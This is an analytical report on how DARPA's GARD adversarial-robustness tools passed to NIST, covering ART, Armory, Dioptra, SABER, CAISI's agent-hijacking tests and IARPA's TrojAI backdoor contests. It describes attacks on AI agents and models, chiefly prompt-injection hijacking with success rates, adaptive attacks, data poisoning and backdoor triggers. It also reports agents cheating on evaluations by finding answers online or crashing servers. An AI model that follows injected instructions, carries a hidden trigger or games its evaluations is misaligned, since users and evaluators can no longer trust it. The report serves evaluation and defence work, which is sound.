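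Cankurt (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, describes ART as a graduated project, the foundation's term for its most established projects. Cankurt counts more than 55 attacks and 30 defences in ART, while the 2018 paper on version 1.0.0 listed 17 attacks. ART had about 6,000 GitHub stars in 2026, over 30 times as many as the original Armory, so it is the best known of the software tools associated with GARD. Much of that popularity may be unrelated to DARPA.

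Development may have slowed. releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* shows 67 releases, an average of about one every five weeks, but the latest one found, version 1.20.1, dates from July 2025. A guide to running the code from the paper by Nicolae and colleagues, last checked on 9 June 2026, reported that nobody had updated the repository for 180 days, or since about mid-December 2025. Mature software can work well for months without changes, but the gap matters more when there is something to fix.

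releasealert.dev also lists a critical vulnerability in ART versions up to 1.20.1, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. It affects a component for Kubeflow, a system that runs machine learning jobs on groups of computers. The component loads saved models in a format that can contain program code as well as numbers, and it doesn't turn on the setting that blocks such code. An attacker could send a tester a model file that runs the attacker's code when the tester opens it.

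People who don't use the Kubeflow component shouldn't be affected. But testers often have to open other people's models, and a company evaluating a supplier's model may have good reason not to trust the file. No release with a fix was found.

### SABER

DARPA's next programme in this area deals with attacks on military systems in the field. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) invited proposals on 12 March 2025. DARPA aims to build an "AI red team", a group that attacks the AI in a military system as an enemy would, to find its weaknesses. It wants this team to be a model whose methods other teams can copy.

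GARD excluded military systems and was limited to published attacks. SABER's red team will attack a self-driving ground vehicle and then a small drone, outdoors, in conditions as close as possible to real use. DARPA argues that earlier research gave attackers unrealistic advantages, such as full access to the model and perfect control of its input. Some of GARD's own tests, such as its speaker identification scenario, gave attackers advantages of this kind.

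The red team can combine printed patches and other physical tricks with attacks on models, hacking and electronic warfare, which uses radio waves, light or other emissions to interfere with sensors. To stop a vehicle from crossing a field, for example, the team could hack into a database and corrupt the images that engineers will use to retrain the vehicle's vision model, or place a patch where the camera will see it. Hacking directly into the steering would break the rules, because the attack has to work through the AI.

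DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness with this formula:

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower P means a more damaging attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The three weights (θ) set how much each factor counts and add up to 1. In each exercise, DARPA wants the score to rise by 40% between the first month and the ninth.

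For example, suppose the weights are equal and a first attack slows the vehicle to 90% of its normal speed, with T and C both at 0.6. The three numbers average 0.7, so the score is about 1.43. If a later attack slows the vehicle to 50% and lowers T and C to 0.5, the score is 2, which meets the 40% goal. But a team could also reach 2 with the vehicle still at 90% of its speed if T and C fell to 0.3. A higher score can therefore come from lower T and C instead of a more harmful attack, so anyone judging a vehicle's safety would need to see P separately.

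The schedule covers 24 months: four for preparation, nine for the ground vehicle, nine for the drone and two to wrap up. DARPA planned to start in early November 2025, but SAM Daily's SABER award notice (2026) dates a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems to 1 February 2026. Kitware (2026) announced its own two-year, $4 million contract that May. If DARPA counts from February, the tests on the ground vehicle will run until early 2027 and the programme will end in early 2028.

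SABER's published plans don't mention GARD, Armory or ART as tools for the red team to use. The nearest thing to a mention is a slide in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* by the programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian (2025). He wrote that no adequate tools existed for red teams to test AI in military operations, and cited ART's documentation as the source of a picture on the same slide. He evidently knew about ART and thought the existing tools were not enough for this job. That is a fair judgement, since a library that alters digital images can't hack into a vehicle or print a patch that resists glare.

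The red team may still use GARD's tools. For the first test of each exercise it must use existing techniques, and ART would be an obvious source of attacks. Kitware works on both JATIC and SABER, so its engineers may bring JATIC's software to SABER. No document was found that confirms either possibility.

SABER does not continue GARD's work on defences. DARPA told applicants in its *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that it was interested in finding vulnerabilities but not in defence, and that making the tested systems more robust was outside the programme's scope. The red team will tell the systems' owners what it finds, and the owners will have to fix the problems themselves.

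Before SABER began, DARPA also named organisations that it expected to take over the programme's results: the Pentagon's operational test office, the Army office that buys training and simulation equipment, and US Cyber Command. Its 2019 plan for GARD had not named any. NIST is not on the SABER list, which DARPA said was incomplete. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* adds the National Security Agency as a partner. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) mentions NIST only as the source of a definition of "red team".

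Civilian laboratories will probably find SABER's results harder to obtain than GARD's. Exercise participants need a Secret clearance or higher, and DARPA has to approve any publication in advance. If the red team improves a GARD tool, the public version may never include the improvement.

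## Do these tools and reports let different laboratories compare results?

Among the tools from DARPA and NIST, the original Armory comes closest to making results comparable. Its scenarios specify most of an evaluation in advance, so two laboratories can run the same test and should get similar scores. Dioptra records whatever test its user designs, and NIST's taxonomy gives attacks shared names. A laboratory that uses either still has to choose the attack and decide how to score the results. NIST's own evaluators of language models and agents have reported using other software.

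### What robust accuracy measures

Robust accuracy has an exact definition:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over allowed δ of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

n is the number of test items, xᵢ is one item, yᵢ is its correct label, f is the model, and δ is the attacker's change to the item. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the model gives the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. Because of the minimum, an item counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly after every change the threat model allows.

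Nobody can try every possible change to an image. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Even if an attacker could only raise each value by one fixed step, lower it by one step or leave it alone, there would be more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ combinations.

An attack searches for a change to the input that makes the model get an item wrong. If it finds none, the model may still fail on that item, because the attack may have missed a change that works. The model's accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. A tester can tighten the bound by running several attacks and counting an item as correct only if the model withstands all of them.

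Formal verification can supply a lower bound on robust accuracy. Suppose a tester proves that no allowed change will fool the model on 120 of 1,000 images, and the best attack leaves 180 correct. Robust accuracy is then between 12% and 18%. Such proofs are rarely practical for large models, so most published scores are only upper bounds.

### Two ways to count

The traffic-sign classifier in the Dioptra example labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly before an attack and 540 during it. Suppose a stronger attack leaves only 180 labeled correctly, and the 100 images the classifier mislabeled before any attack stay mislabeled.

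| | Correct images | Share of all 1,000 | Share of the 900 first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 900 | 90% | 100% |
| First attack | 540 | 54% | 60% |
| Stronger attack | 180 | 18% | 20% |

HEART's glossary calls the percentage of all images "robust accuracy" and the percentage of initially correct images "adversarial accuracy". But a second entry defines robust accuracy as accuracy "on adversarial examples created by an adversarial attack". A tester who attacks only the 900 images that the model got right could interpret this to mean that 60% is the robust accuracy.

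Readers can convert one measure into the other (60% of 90% is 54%) if the laboratory also publishes the accuracy without an attack. Otherwise, the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second classifier gets 70% of images right without an attack and still gets 70% of those right under the first attack. Its adversarial accuracy is higher than the first classifier's (70% against 60%), but its robust accuracy is lower (49% against 54%).

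The formula always counts the 100 misclassified images as wrong, because an attacker is allowed to leave an image unchanged. But the basic fast gradient method in ART pushes an image away from the model's current label, even when that label is wrong, and may push it towards the right one. If the first attack corrected 20 of the 100, a tester who scored the altered images directly would report 56% instead of 54%.

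These differences are small compared with the effect of the attack. One laboratory could report 54% and another 18% for the same classifier, images and formula because the second used a better attack.

Readers may learn little from a published score. HEART's *Patch Attack*, a guide for testers, lists two runs from December 2024 that used the same model, the same dataset and an attack with the same name. In the first run, on 50 images, accuracy fell 15 percentage points, from 81.67% to 66.67%. In the second, on 100 images, it fell 6 points, from 78.17% to 72.17%.

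HEART published these figures to help testers estimate time and memory, not as a benchmark. The table omits the attack's strength and number of steps, so a reader can't tell whether the settings changed or the extra images were harder to attack. The scores also can't be plain shares of images, because 81.67% of 50 images is 40.8 images. Each image may have several labels that HEART scored separately.

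Chance alone could explain a sizeable difference between two laboratories' results, because a simple proportion of about 67% measured on a random sample of 50 images has a 95% margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points. NIST addressed this problem for language model benchmarks in AI 800-3, published in February 2026. According to Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST separates a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and calculates the uncertainty differently for each. The same distinction would help with attacked images, because two laboratories that use the same 50 images can compare two models on those images but may learn little about how the models would do on others.

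### Attacks designed for the defence

The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* calls an evaluation that uses only non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". Evaluators should try to break a defence by any means its threat model allows, rather than rely only on weak attacks such as the fast gradient method.

The three-pixel classifier from earlier shows why. It calculates z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ and labels an image a stop sign if z is above zero. Suppose its owner adds a defence that sets every pixel of 0.5 or more to 1 and every other pixel to 0. The image (0.6, 0.3, 0.5) becomes (1, 0, 1), and z is 3.

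A small change to any of the original pixels usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient through the defence is zero. The fast gradient method then leaves the image unchanged, and the defence appears perfect. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient. With ε = 0.2, the attacker changes the image to (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), which the defence rounds to (0, 1, 0). This makes z equal to −3, so the classifier no longer recognises the stop sign. The defence has stopped the standard attack without making the classifier any safer at this value of ε.

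HEART refers testers to Tramèr and colleagues for the reasons attacks fail. That group broke 13 published defences with adaptive attacks in 2020.

Adaptive attacks make results harder to compare because the attack has to change with the defence. If two laboratories run an identical attack on two defences, they may test one much less severely than the other. If each laboratory designs its own attack, the scores depend partly on its skill and patience. A careless laboratory will report higher robust accuracy than a careful one for the same defence.

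This problem has no complete solution, but laboratories can agree on the attacker's limits and how much computing time to spend, and publish their attack code so that others can try to improve it. The lowest score anyone obtains within those limits is the best available estimate.

### What the laboratories have to agree on

To compare two figures, laboratories need the same test items, prepared the same way, and the same rules for the attacker. They also need to describe the attack precisely and count the results the same way. To check each other's work, they also need the same model, including any defence.

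| | Original Armory | armory-library | Dioptra | NIST AI 100-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Supplied with many scenarios | User supplies | User supplies | None |
| Attacker's limits | Set by the scenario and its configuration file | User sets | User sets | Terms for describing them |
| Attack | Named in the configuration file, with its settings | User chooses, usually from Armory or ART | User supplies | Names and identifiers for types of attack |
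| Attack adapted to a new defence | User has to write it | User has to write it | User has to write it | None |
| Score | Ready-made metrics | Ready-made metrics | Whatever the user's code calculates | None |
| Record of the run | Saved configuration and results | Parameters and results in MLflow | Snapshots, settings and results | None |

The original Armory therefore standardizes most of what two laboratories need to compare results, if both use the same version and don't change the settings. Its replacement, armory-library, standardizes less. Two Six Labs' tutorial for it, *Getting Started*, says that users will typically supply the model and dataset themselves. The tutorial is also unfinished. It has a row of question marks where it should explain why one kind of dataset needs an adapter, and the code for the adapter is missing. An outsider who had to guess might prepare the data differently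 from Two Six's own engineers.

Pixel formats can complicate comparisons here, as in Dioptra. One of the tutorial's example models takes values from −1 to 1, so the same ε allows half as large a change to the image as it would on a scale from 0 to 1. Armory-library's records would help two laboratories find the discrepancy later.

Unlike Dioptra, RobustBench, the academic leaderboard that NIST's taxonomy team regards as promising, fixes the threat model and a standard set of attacks, and researchers submit models. This makes it much easier to compare two entries, but the ranking applies only to that threat model. A model that does well against small pixel changes may still fail against a printed patch. The standard attacks may also miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find.

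NIST left Dioptra more open so that researchers could test defences in a wider range of conditions than a leaderboard with one threat model allows. But even if a laboratory tests hundreds of combinations, its results can be compared with another laboratory's only if both have tested some of the same ones, and NIST has not proposed a common set to start with.

### Has anybody published results from Dioptra?

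We found no published study, government report or competition with results from Dioptra. People may still be using it, since a company that tests a supplier's model before buying it has little reason to publish the results, and researchers don't always name the software they used to run their experiments.

NIST lists intended uses for Dioptra but names no organisation that has used the platform for any of them. In an August 2026 update to its page on AI security, NIST still describes the platform as under development, more than five years after Dioptra's first documentation appeared.

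NIST has started another programme, AITE, that does set common tests. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that the agency announced it in July 2026. Outside experts contribute datasets and tasks, developers submit models, and NIST scores every model with the same metrics. It keeps the test data private so that developers can't train on them. The first tasks test models that process both images and text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public safety.

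AITE therefore sets the data and the scoring, which Dioptra leaves to its users. But it measures ordinary performance, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it will test the models against deliberate attacks. No record was found of AITE running on Dioptra, although NIST lists challenges of this kind among the platform's intended uses.

The Energy Department has also built a testbed, called Mjölnir, with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*, utilities and other energy organisations can upload models to it and attack them. The department promises "apples-to-apples comparisons" that show which model is most robust and by how much. NIST wanted something similar from Dioptra. No record was found of which software Mjölnir uses, so it could contain ART or even Dioptra.

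### The software behind CAISI's evaluations

NIST's most prominent evaluations of AI models come from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the U.S. AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests advanced language models, especially Chinese ones, and publishes the results. Its reports from 2025 and 2026 do not list Dioptra or any GARD tool as the software used for these tests.

The evaluation software that CAISI names is mostly Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on programming and hacking tasks using Inspect's built-in ReAct agent, which lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. It used the same agent that summer for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI also rewrote ExploitBench, a university benchmark on exploiting software vulnerabilities, to run in Inspect.

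In the GLM-5.2 report, "ART" stands for automated red-teaming, an internal CAISI system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. It is unrelated to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

The record of the software CAISI used is less complete for 2025. In January, CAISI ran experiments with agents using AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich, which it connected to Inspect. In September, according to NIST, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. No record was found of the software it used for that evaluation. For its test of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, CAISI referred readers to the methods in the DeepSeek report.

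Dioptra, a platform built at NIST for testing AI models, does not appear in the published methods of CAISI, NIST's main evaluator of language models. This does not show that CAISI tried Dioptra and rejected it. CAISI may have chosen Inspect because it was already working with the British institute, or because Inspect had ready-made agents and benchmarks.

### Why tools for image classifiers don't suit agents

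Much of CAISI's security work deals with agent hijacking, its term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take a harmful action. The formula for robust accuracy shows why tools like ART and Armory aren't well suited to this problem.

The formula adds a change δ to an input x. Pixels are numbers, so an attack can increase one by 0.2 and a threat model can limit the increase. Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change, and an attacker who can email the agent can write anything in the email. Limiting the email's length wouldn't reliably limit the damage, because one well-chosen sentence may do more harm than a page. Searching for harmful strings with gradients also requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give to outsiders.

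The formula also assumes a single model f that gives a single answer. But an agent's behaviour depends on its prompt, its tools and the software that connects them, as well as on the model, and the model may act differently when it receives the same input twice.

There is also no correct label y, so the tester has to check what the agent does to find out whether an attack has worked. In AgentDojo, for example, the agent works in a simulated office, travel service, Slack workspace or bank. The user gives it a legitimate task, and the agent comes across data containing a malicious one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. Armory's scenarios were built to compare labels and bounding boxes, and have no simulated inbox from which an agent could send an email.

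Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes a benchmark that also measures how well agents do their legitimate work. Without this second score, an agent that refused to read any email would look perfectly secure.

The need for adaptive attacks applies almost unchanged to AI agents. For CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, American and British testers attacked an agent powered by the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks well. They developed new attacks on one set of tasks in the simulated office, then tried them on other tasks there. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the agent's environment.

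In another test, CAISI tried five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always produce at least one success. Some of the attacks must therefore have been much harder than others, a difference the average doesn't show. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, because stealing files can matter more than sending a harmless email, even if it succeeds less often.

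Laboratories must therefore also agree on the number of attempts. Otherwise, one could report 57% and another 80% for the same agent and the same attacks. With enough attempts, a pass-or-fail result becomes useless. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 advanced models and succeeded at least once against every model.

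The models still differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was less likely. A laboratory that reuses attacks from tests on a weak model to test a strong one may therefore overestimate the strong model's security.

### Can laboratories compare results for agents?

CAISI takes care to make its own results comparable. In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, it tried 31 public hijacking attacks on each model. For each combination of malicious task and hiding place (an email, calendar event or document), it used one set of scenarios to select the best attack and another to measure that attack's success. If it had used the same scenarios for both, lucky results would have made the attacks look stronger than they were.

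A second laboratory could use the same 31 attacks and get a different success rate. If one attack works in half the scenarios and another works only in the other half, CAISI's method would choose one of them and report 50%. A laboratory that counted a scenario as hijacked if any attack worked would report 100%. That method is closer to the minimum in the robust accuracy formula.

None of the public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI's automated system developed attacks specifically for it, the model resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American closed ones. This adaptive test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, so it is rather weak evidence for a general ranking.

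Other laboratories can't repeat these hijacking tests exactly, because CAISI keeps the benchmark, HijackEval, private. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass the test, but it also forces outsiders to trust CAISI's results. For now, readers can use HijackEval to compare the models CAISI has tested, but not to compare results from different laboratories.

CAISI uses public benchmarks to check its setup against other people's. Before it tested GLM-5.2, it reproduced the developer's scores on one science and one mathematics benchmark to check that it was running the model correctly. It also found that mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without a prompt recommended by the developer. Two laboratories could easily get results that far apart if only one of them knew about the prompt.

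On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI thinks differences in prompts, agent software and token limits probably explain the gap. It allows 500,000 weighted tokens (units of text) per problem. An output token counts as 1, a unique input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, unique or repeated, adds 0.02. A run with 200,000 output tokens, 400,000 unique input tokens and 5 million total input tokens would use 392,000 weighted tokens. Another laboratory with a 500,000-token limit might count tokens differently and stop the agent earlier or later.

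Even one organization's results can be hard to compare if its tests change over time. CAISI used more questions to measure censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking than it had in its DeepSeek report, and it warned that readers couldn't compare the two sets of scores directly.

Scores also depend on what each laboratory allows agents to do. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents sometimes found answers on the internet or crashed a server instead of exploiting the intended weakness. On CAISI's internal version of one hacking benchmark, at least 4.8% of the logs contained a success obtained by cheating. A laboratory that blocks internet access or rejects such solutions will report lower scores than one that doesn't. Hamin and Edelman want evaluators to standardise what agents may do in each benchmark.

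AgentDojo is a better example of sharing than anything found for Dioptra. Researchers at ETH Zurich created it, the U.S. AI Safety Institute corrected errors and added tasks, and the British institute's Inspect collection includes the extended version. The original project has accepted most of the corrections, according to the U.S. institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. Laboratories in several countries can therefore start from the same scenarios, but they have to report which version they used because the extended one contains different tasks.

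### What NIST has added for agents

No record was found of a standard test for language models or agents in Dioptra, or of a feature added specifically for prompt injection. Dioptra's documentation still uses attacks on image classifiers as the main example. A user could write a Python task that calls a language model or starts an Inspect evaluation, and Dioptra would record the settings and results. This might help a laboratory keep all its experiments in one place, but it wouldn't make the scores more comparable unless other laboratories adopted the same task.

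NIST's guidance has changed more than its testbed. Jamison reported that CAISI was seeking comments in February 2026 on a draft of AI 800-2, which covers how to design and use automated benchmarks for language models. That November, NIST published a draft successor to the AI 100-2 taxonomy, numbered SP 2400-102. The draft focuses on agents, according to NIST (2026), and has a separate index for attacks on them.

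Maia Hamin of NIST, who co-wrote the CAISI post on cheating, has joined Vassilev and colleagues, so the taxonomy has at least one author with direct experience of evaluating agents. The index should help laboratories confirm that they are testing the same type of attack, but they will still have to agree on the tasks, tools, number of attempts and scoring. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 18 December 2026.

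## Where did the handoff from DARPA to NIST fall short, and why?

The handoff fell short after DARPA released GARD's tools to the public. No document shows NIST turning them into tests that other laboratories could repeat. The most likely reason is that nobody had assigned NIST a role in GARD. NIST did have a role in TrojAI, a programme on hidden backdoors that IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, ran over much the same years. NIST trained TrojAI's test models and hosted its public leaderboard, and other researchers were still using the models in 2025.

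### Where the chain breaks

A research tool has to be released, reused, adopted and maintained before it becomes a shared resource. DARPA completed the release in December 2021.

There is little evidence that NIST reused GARD's work. NIST may have taken some of Dioptra's attacks from ART, but ART is older than GARD. Nothing shows that NIST took Armory's scenarios or APRICOT's photographs. The scenarios would have helped most in making results comparable.

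Adoption was mainly military, with some of the tools going to the CDAO. Two Six Technologies develops Armory's successor, IBM's team maintains ART, and NIST maintains Dioptra, but none of them maintains a common set of tests for the others to run.

### No job for NIST

DARPA's 2019 plan included a Government Evaluator, a role that would have suited NIST, though MITRE may have filled it. The evaluator would work on the contractor's testbed, "possibly adding to it". A NIST team in that role would have known every scenario by the time the programme ended, and would have had its own reasons to keep them working.

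The plan also named no recipient for the testbed, and the budget plans that DefenseScoop described in 2024 were for other parts of the Defense Department. The documents fit well with the explanation that the handoff fell short because no civilian agency had a duty to take over the tools.

No one was responsible for the transfer because it had no named recipient. But the software was free and NIST could have downloaded it without being asked, so the lack of a recipient doesn't explain why NIST's developers apparently never chose to adopt the scenarios on their own.

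### Timing and purpose

The handoff fell short partly because of timing. Booth and colleagues had documented a working testbed by June 2021, six months before DARPA's announcement. By the time of that announcement, NIST would have had to throw away its own design to start from Armory.

Timing can't explain what happened later, though, because NIST took another 31 months after the announcement to reach version 1.0.0 of Dioptra. Dioptra runs any Python function, so NIST could have added a few of Armory's scenarios as examples in that time without changing the platform.

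The two agencies also had different goals, because DARPA wanted to know which defences work and NIST was developing the measurement method itself. A contest between defences needs fixed rules, but NIST needed a research platform where it could vary them.

This justifies writing separate software, but not the lack of common tests. NIST could have included a few fixed experiments in Dioptra as a shared reference and left users free to ignore them.

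### Money and staff

DARPA's funding for GARD ended on schedule after fiscal year 2024. The 2025 budget request included an additional $310 million for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative on trustworthy AI, so DARPA was still interested in the subject but had moved on to new research, as it normally does.

Armory's history suggests that funding mattered. Its developers continued the work that JATIC funded and postponed the work on poisoning. If a civilian agency had paid to maintain the poisoning scenarios, those scenarios might well have survived too.

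It is harder to say whether NIST lacked the resources, because its public descriptions of Dioptra don't give the platform's budget or annual staffing. Author lists are a crude substitute. Only four of the 15 people credited on Dioptra in 2024 were from NIST. The final report on TrojAI credits at least ten people from NIST, none of whom was among the five people credited on Dioptra's 2021 documentation.

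NIST therefore had people who could build tests for attacks on machine learning, but they were working on another agency's programme. If IARPA paid for their time, as sponsors of such programmes often do, NIST lacked money for this particular job more than it lacked skill. But an author list doesn't show how much time each person spent, and the ten may each have done a small part.

### The move to language models

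GARD's tools had little time to become established before the field changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 11 months after DARPA's announcement. Officials who had worried about attacks such as stickers on road signs now had to consider chatbots, and later agents.

In August 2026 NIST listed six AI security efforts, including Dioptra and a set of control overlays for AI. The overlays will cover five situations, three of them involving language models or agents, and NIST intends to draw on its AI 100-2 taxonomy for them. Using the results of one project in another is much easier when a single laboratory is responsible for both.

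The shift to language models probably reduced demand for Armory's scenarios after 2022. It explains the earlier gap less well, and Armory could have adapted to it. TrojAI began with image classifiers in 2020 and was testing language models by 2024. Its organisers could follow the field because they still had a programme, a budget and a test team when language models arrived. GARD also ran until 2024, but DARPA had designed it around images, sound and video.

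### Was the open release the plan all along?

A defender of DARPA could argue that nothing went wrong, because the public release was the civilian handoff and NIST was free to take whatever it found useful. In 2021 Bruce Draper, GARD's programme manager, called the public collection of tools "a starting point", and Matt Turek of DARPA later described open release as a way to raise defences broadly.

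The choice of the CDAO also makes sense, because a Defense Department agency would naturally look for a military customer before a civilian one.

NIST had good reasons to build something more general. GARD excluded privacy attacks, which NIST's 2019 taxonomy had included. GARD's scenarios also dealt with sensor data, while NIST wanted a platform that could eventually measure fairness or safety. If NIST had adopted Armory in 2021, it would have depended on software whose developers now direct outside users elsewhere.

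These are strong points about what each agency intended. They are less convincing about the result, because DARPA had also asked for a testbed that other organisations could use. Free software meets that standard only while someone keeps it working. More documents could settle much of the disagreement:

| Question | Would suggest a missed handoff | Would suggest the release was enough |
|---|---|---|
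| What did DARPA intend? | A plan for a civilian recipient that DARPA later dropped | A transition plan that counts the open release as delivery |
| Why did NIST write its own platform? | Signs that Dioptra's developers never examined Armory | Design notes in which they tried Armory and explained why it didn't fit |
| Did NIST reuse anything? | Dioptra code with no trace of GARD's work | Dioptra code that imports features GARD paid for |
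| Did outsiders benefit? | Requests for help with Armory that nobody answered | Published tests by organisations with no part in GARD |

### NIST's part in TrojAI

TrojAI is a useful comparison with GARD because the two programmes started at almost the same time. Both held their first meetings for applicants in February 2019. DARPA planned to begin GARD that December, and IARPA began TrojAI in 2020. Both dealt with backdoors, though GARD also covered other attacks.

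*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme in which IARPA sought a tool to detect backdoors in finished models. IARPA wanted this because many organisations use models that someone else trained and can't inspect the training data.

NIST and other test teams turned this into a series of contests called rounds. For each round they trained models, some clean and some with a backdoor. Contestants practised on a public set of models and wrote a detector, a program that takes a model and returns the probability that it has a backdoor. They submitted the detector in a software container, and a NIST server ran it on models they had never seen and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Teams without IARPA funding could enter too.

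The rounds covered a widening range of tasks, including these:

| Round | What the models did |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classified images |
| March 2021 | Judged the sentiment of a text |
| September 2021 | Answered questions about a text |
| July 2022 | Detected objects in images |
| December 2022 | Looked for malware in PDF files |
| July 2023 | Chose actions in a simulated world |
| February 2024 | Looked for hackers' control signals in network traffic |
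| April 2024 | Generated text (large language models) |
| June 2024 | Classified images; contestants had to remove the backdoor |
| October 2024 | Followed instructions in text; contestants had to remove the backdoor |

IARPA extended the programme in 2022 and added the removal of backdoors, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical.

### How the leaderboard scored detectors

The organisers used two scores. One is cross-entropy, which penalises a detector for being confident and wrong:

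cross-entropy = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Here n is the number of models, yᵢ is 1 if model i has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't, and pᵢ is the detector's probability that model i has one. Lower scores are better, and a detector that always outputs 50% scores 0.69.

The other score is ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of being backdoored than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

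The scores can disagree. Suppose a round has two clean models and two with backdoors:

| | Clean models | Backdoored models | Cross-entropy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10%, 20% | 80%, 90% | 0.16 | 1 |
| Detector B | 1%, 2% | 3%, 4% | 1.69 | 1 |

Detector B ranks the models perfectly, but its cross-entropy is far worse than guessing because it gives every model a high probability of being clean. A user could fix this by lowering the alarm threshold. Reese and colleagues had trouble with their original metrics and came to rely on both scores, so that a detector with badly scaled probabilities would still get credit for telling the models apart.

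The leaderboard produced comparable figures almost immediately. *Cassandra* (2020), a paper on one of the earliest detectors, shows the standings on 10 June 2020. Cassandra had a ROC-AUC of 0.983 and a cross-entropy of 0.160, while the best figures from its rivals were 0.958 and 0.288. NIST's server had run all the detectors on the same hidden models, so no team had an easier test. GARD's public summaries contain no similar comparison of the defences DARPA funded.

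### What the rounds found

Of the methods for finding backdoors, weight analysis and trigger inversion did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked well on small models, but less well on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that forces the model into a particular behaviour. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

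Some clean models had weaknesses that resembled backdoors and that an attacker could exploit, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow. Detectors often raised false alarms over these models. The organisers knew which models they had tampered with, but they couldn't tell from this whether a clean model was safe.

Detectors also tended to overfit to the round they were built for. Many still worked when the model architecture changed but were very sensitive to settings such as how long the test team had trained the models. A method that worked on images usually needed a lot of rework for text. Combinations of detectors from several teams did better than combinations from one team, although their performance on further held-out models varied.

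No team found a way to guarantee that a backdoor was gone. The better methods made the trigger less effective while keeping most of the model's ordinary accuracy, but some of the backdoor could remain.

Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security problem, yet four teams achieved a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 in the April 2024 round. That round was easier than the real problem because each backdoor used one fixed string as its trigger and another as its response. The programme didn't test the largest models or agents.

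The choice of test models made the round even easier. NIST admitted a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute later tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 rejected models with less reliable triggers. Scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and the same experiment on an earlier question-answering round found a median drop in score of less than 0.05. But an attacker who can try a trigger many times may accept one that often fails, so the 95% rule probably excluded some realistic attacks.

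### Was NIST's early role decisive, or was the task easier?

TrojAI's task was easier to standardise because a detector gives a yes-or-no result for a model that doesn't change. NIST could train the models once, hide them, and give every contestant the same test.

GARD had to measure how a defended model performs against an attacker, who should adapt to each defence. DARPA recognised the difficulty in 2019, when it warned that one of its secondary scores, the accuracy a model still loses with the defence in place, "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense". It also excluded methods that only detect attacks, although detection is the kind of problem best suited to a leaderboard.

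Scoring became more complicated once TrojAI asked contestants to repair models, as GARD had asked its teams to defend them. TrojAI's organisers started with detection and reached removal only in the final year. They then needed a new metric, fidelity, to balance making the trigger fail against keeping the model accurate.

Even though the task was easy, someone still had to train the models for each round, keep the test set secret, run other people's software safely and publish the results. Reese and colleagues describe this as a serious engineering problem that got worse as models grew. NIST did this work during the research, so it never had to take over a finished testbed from another group.

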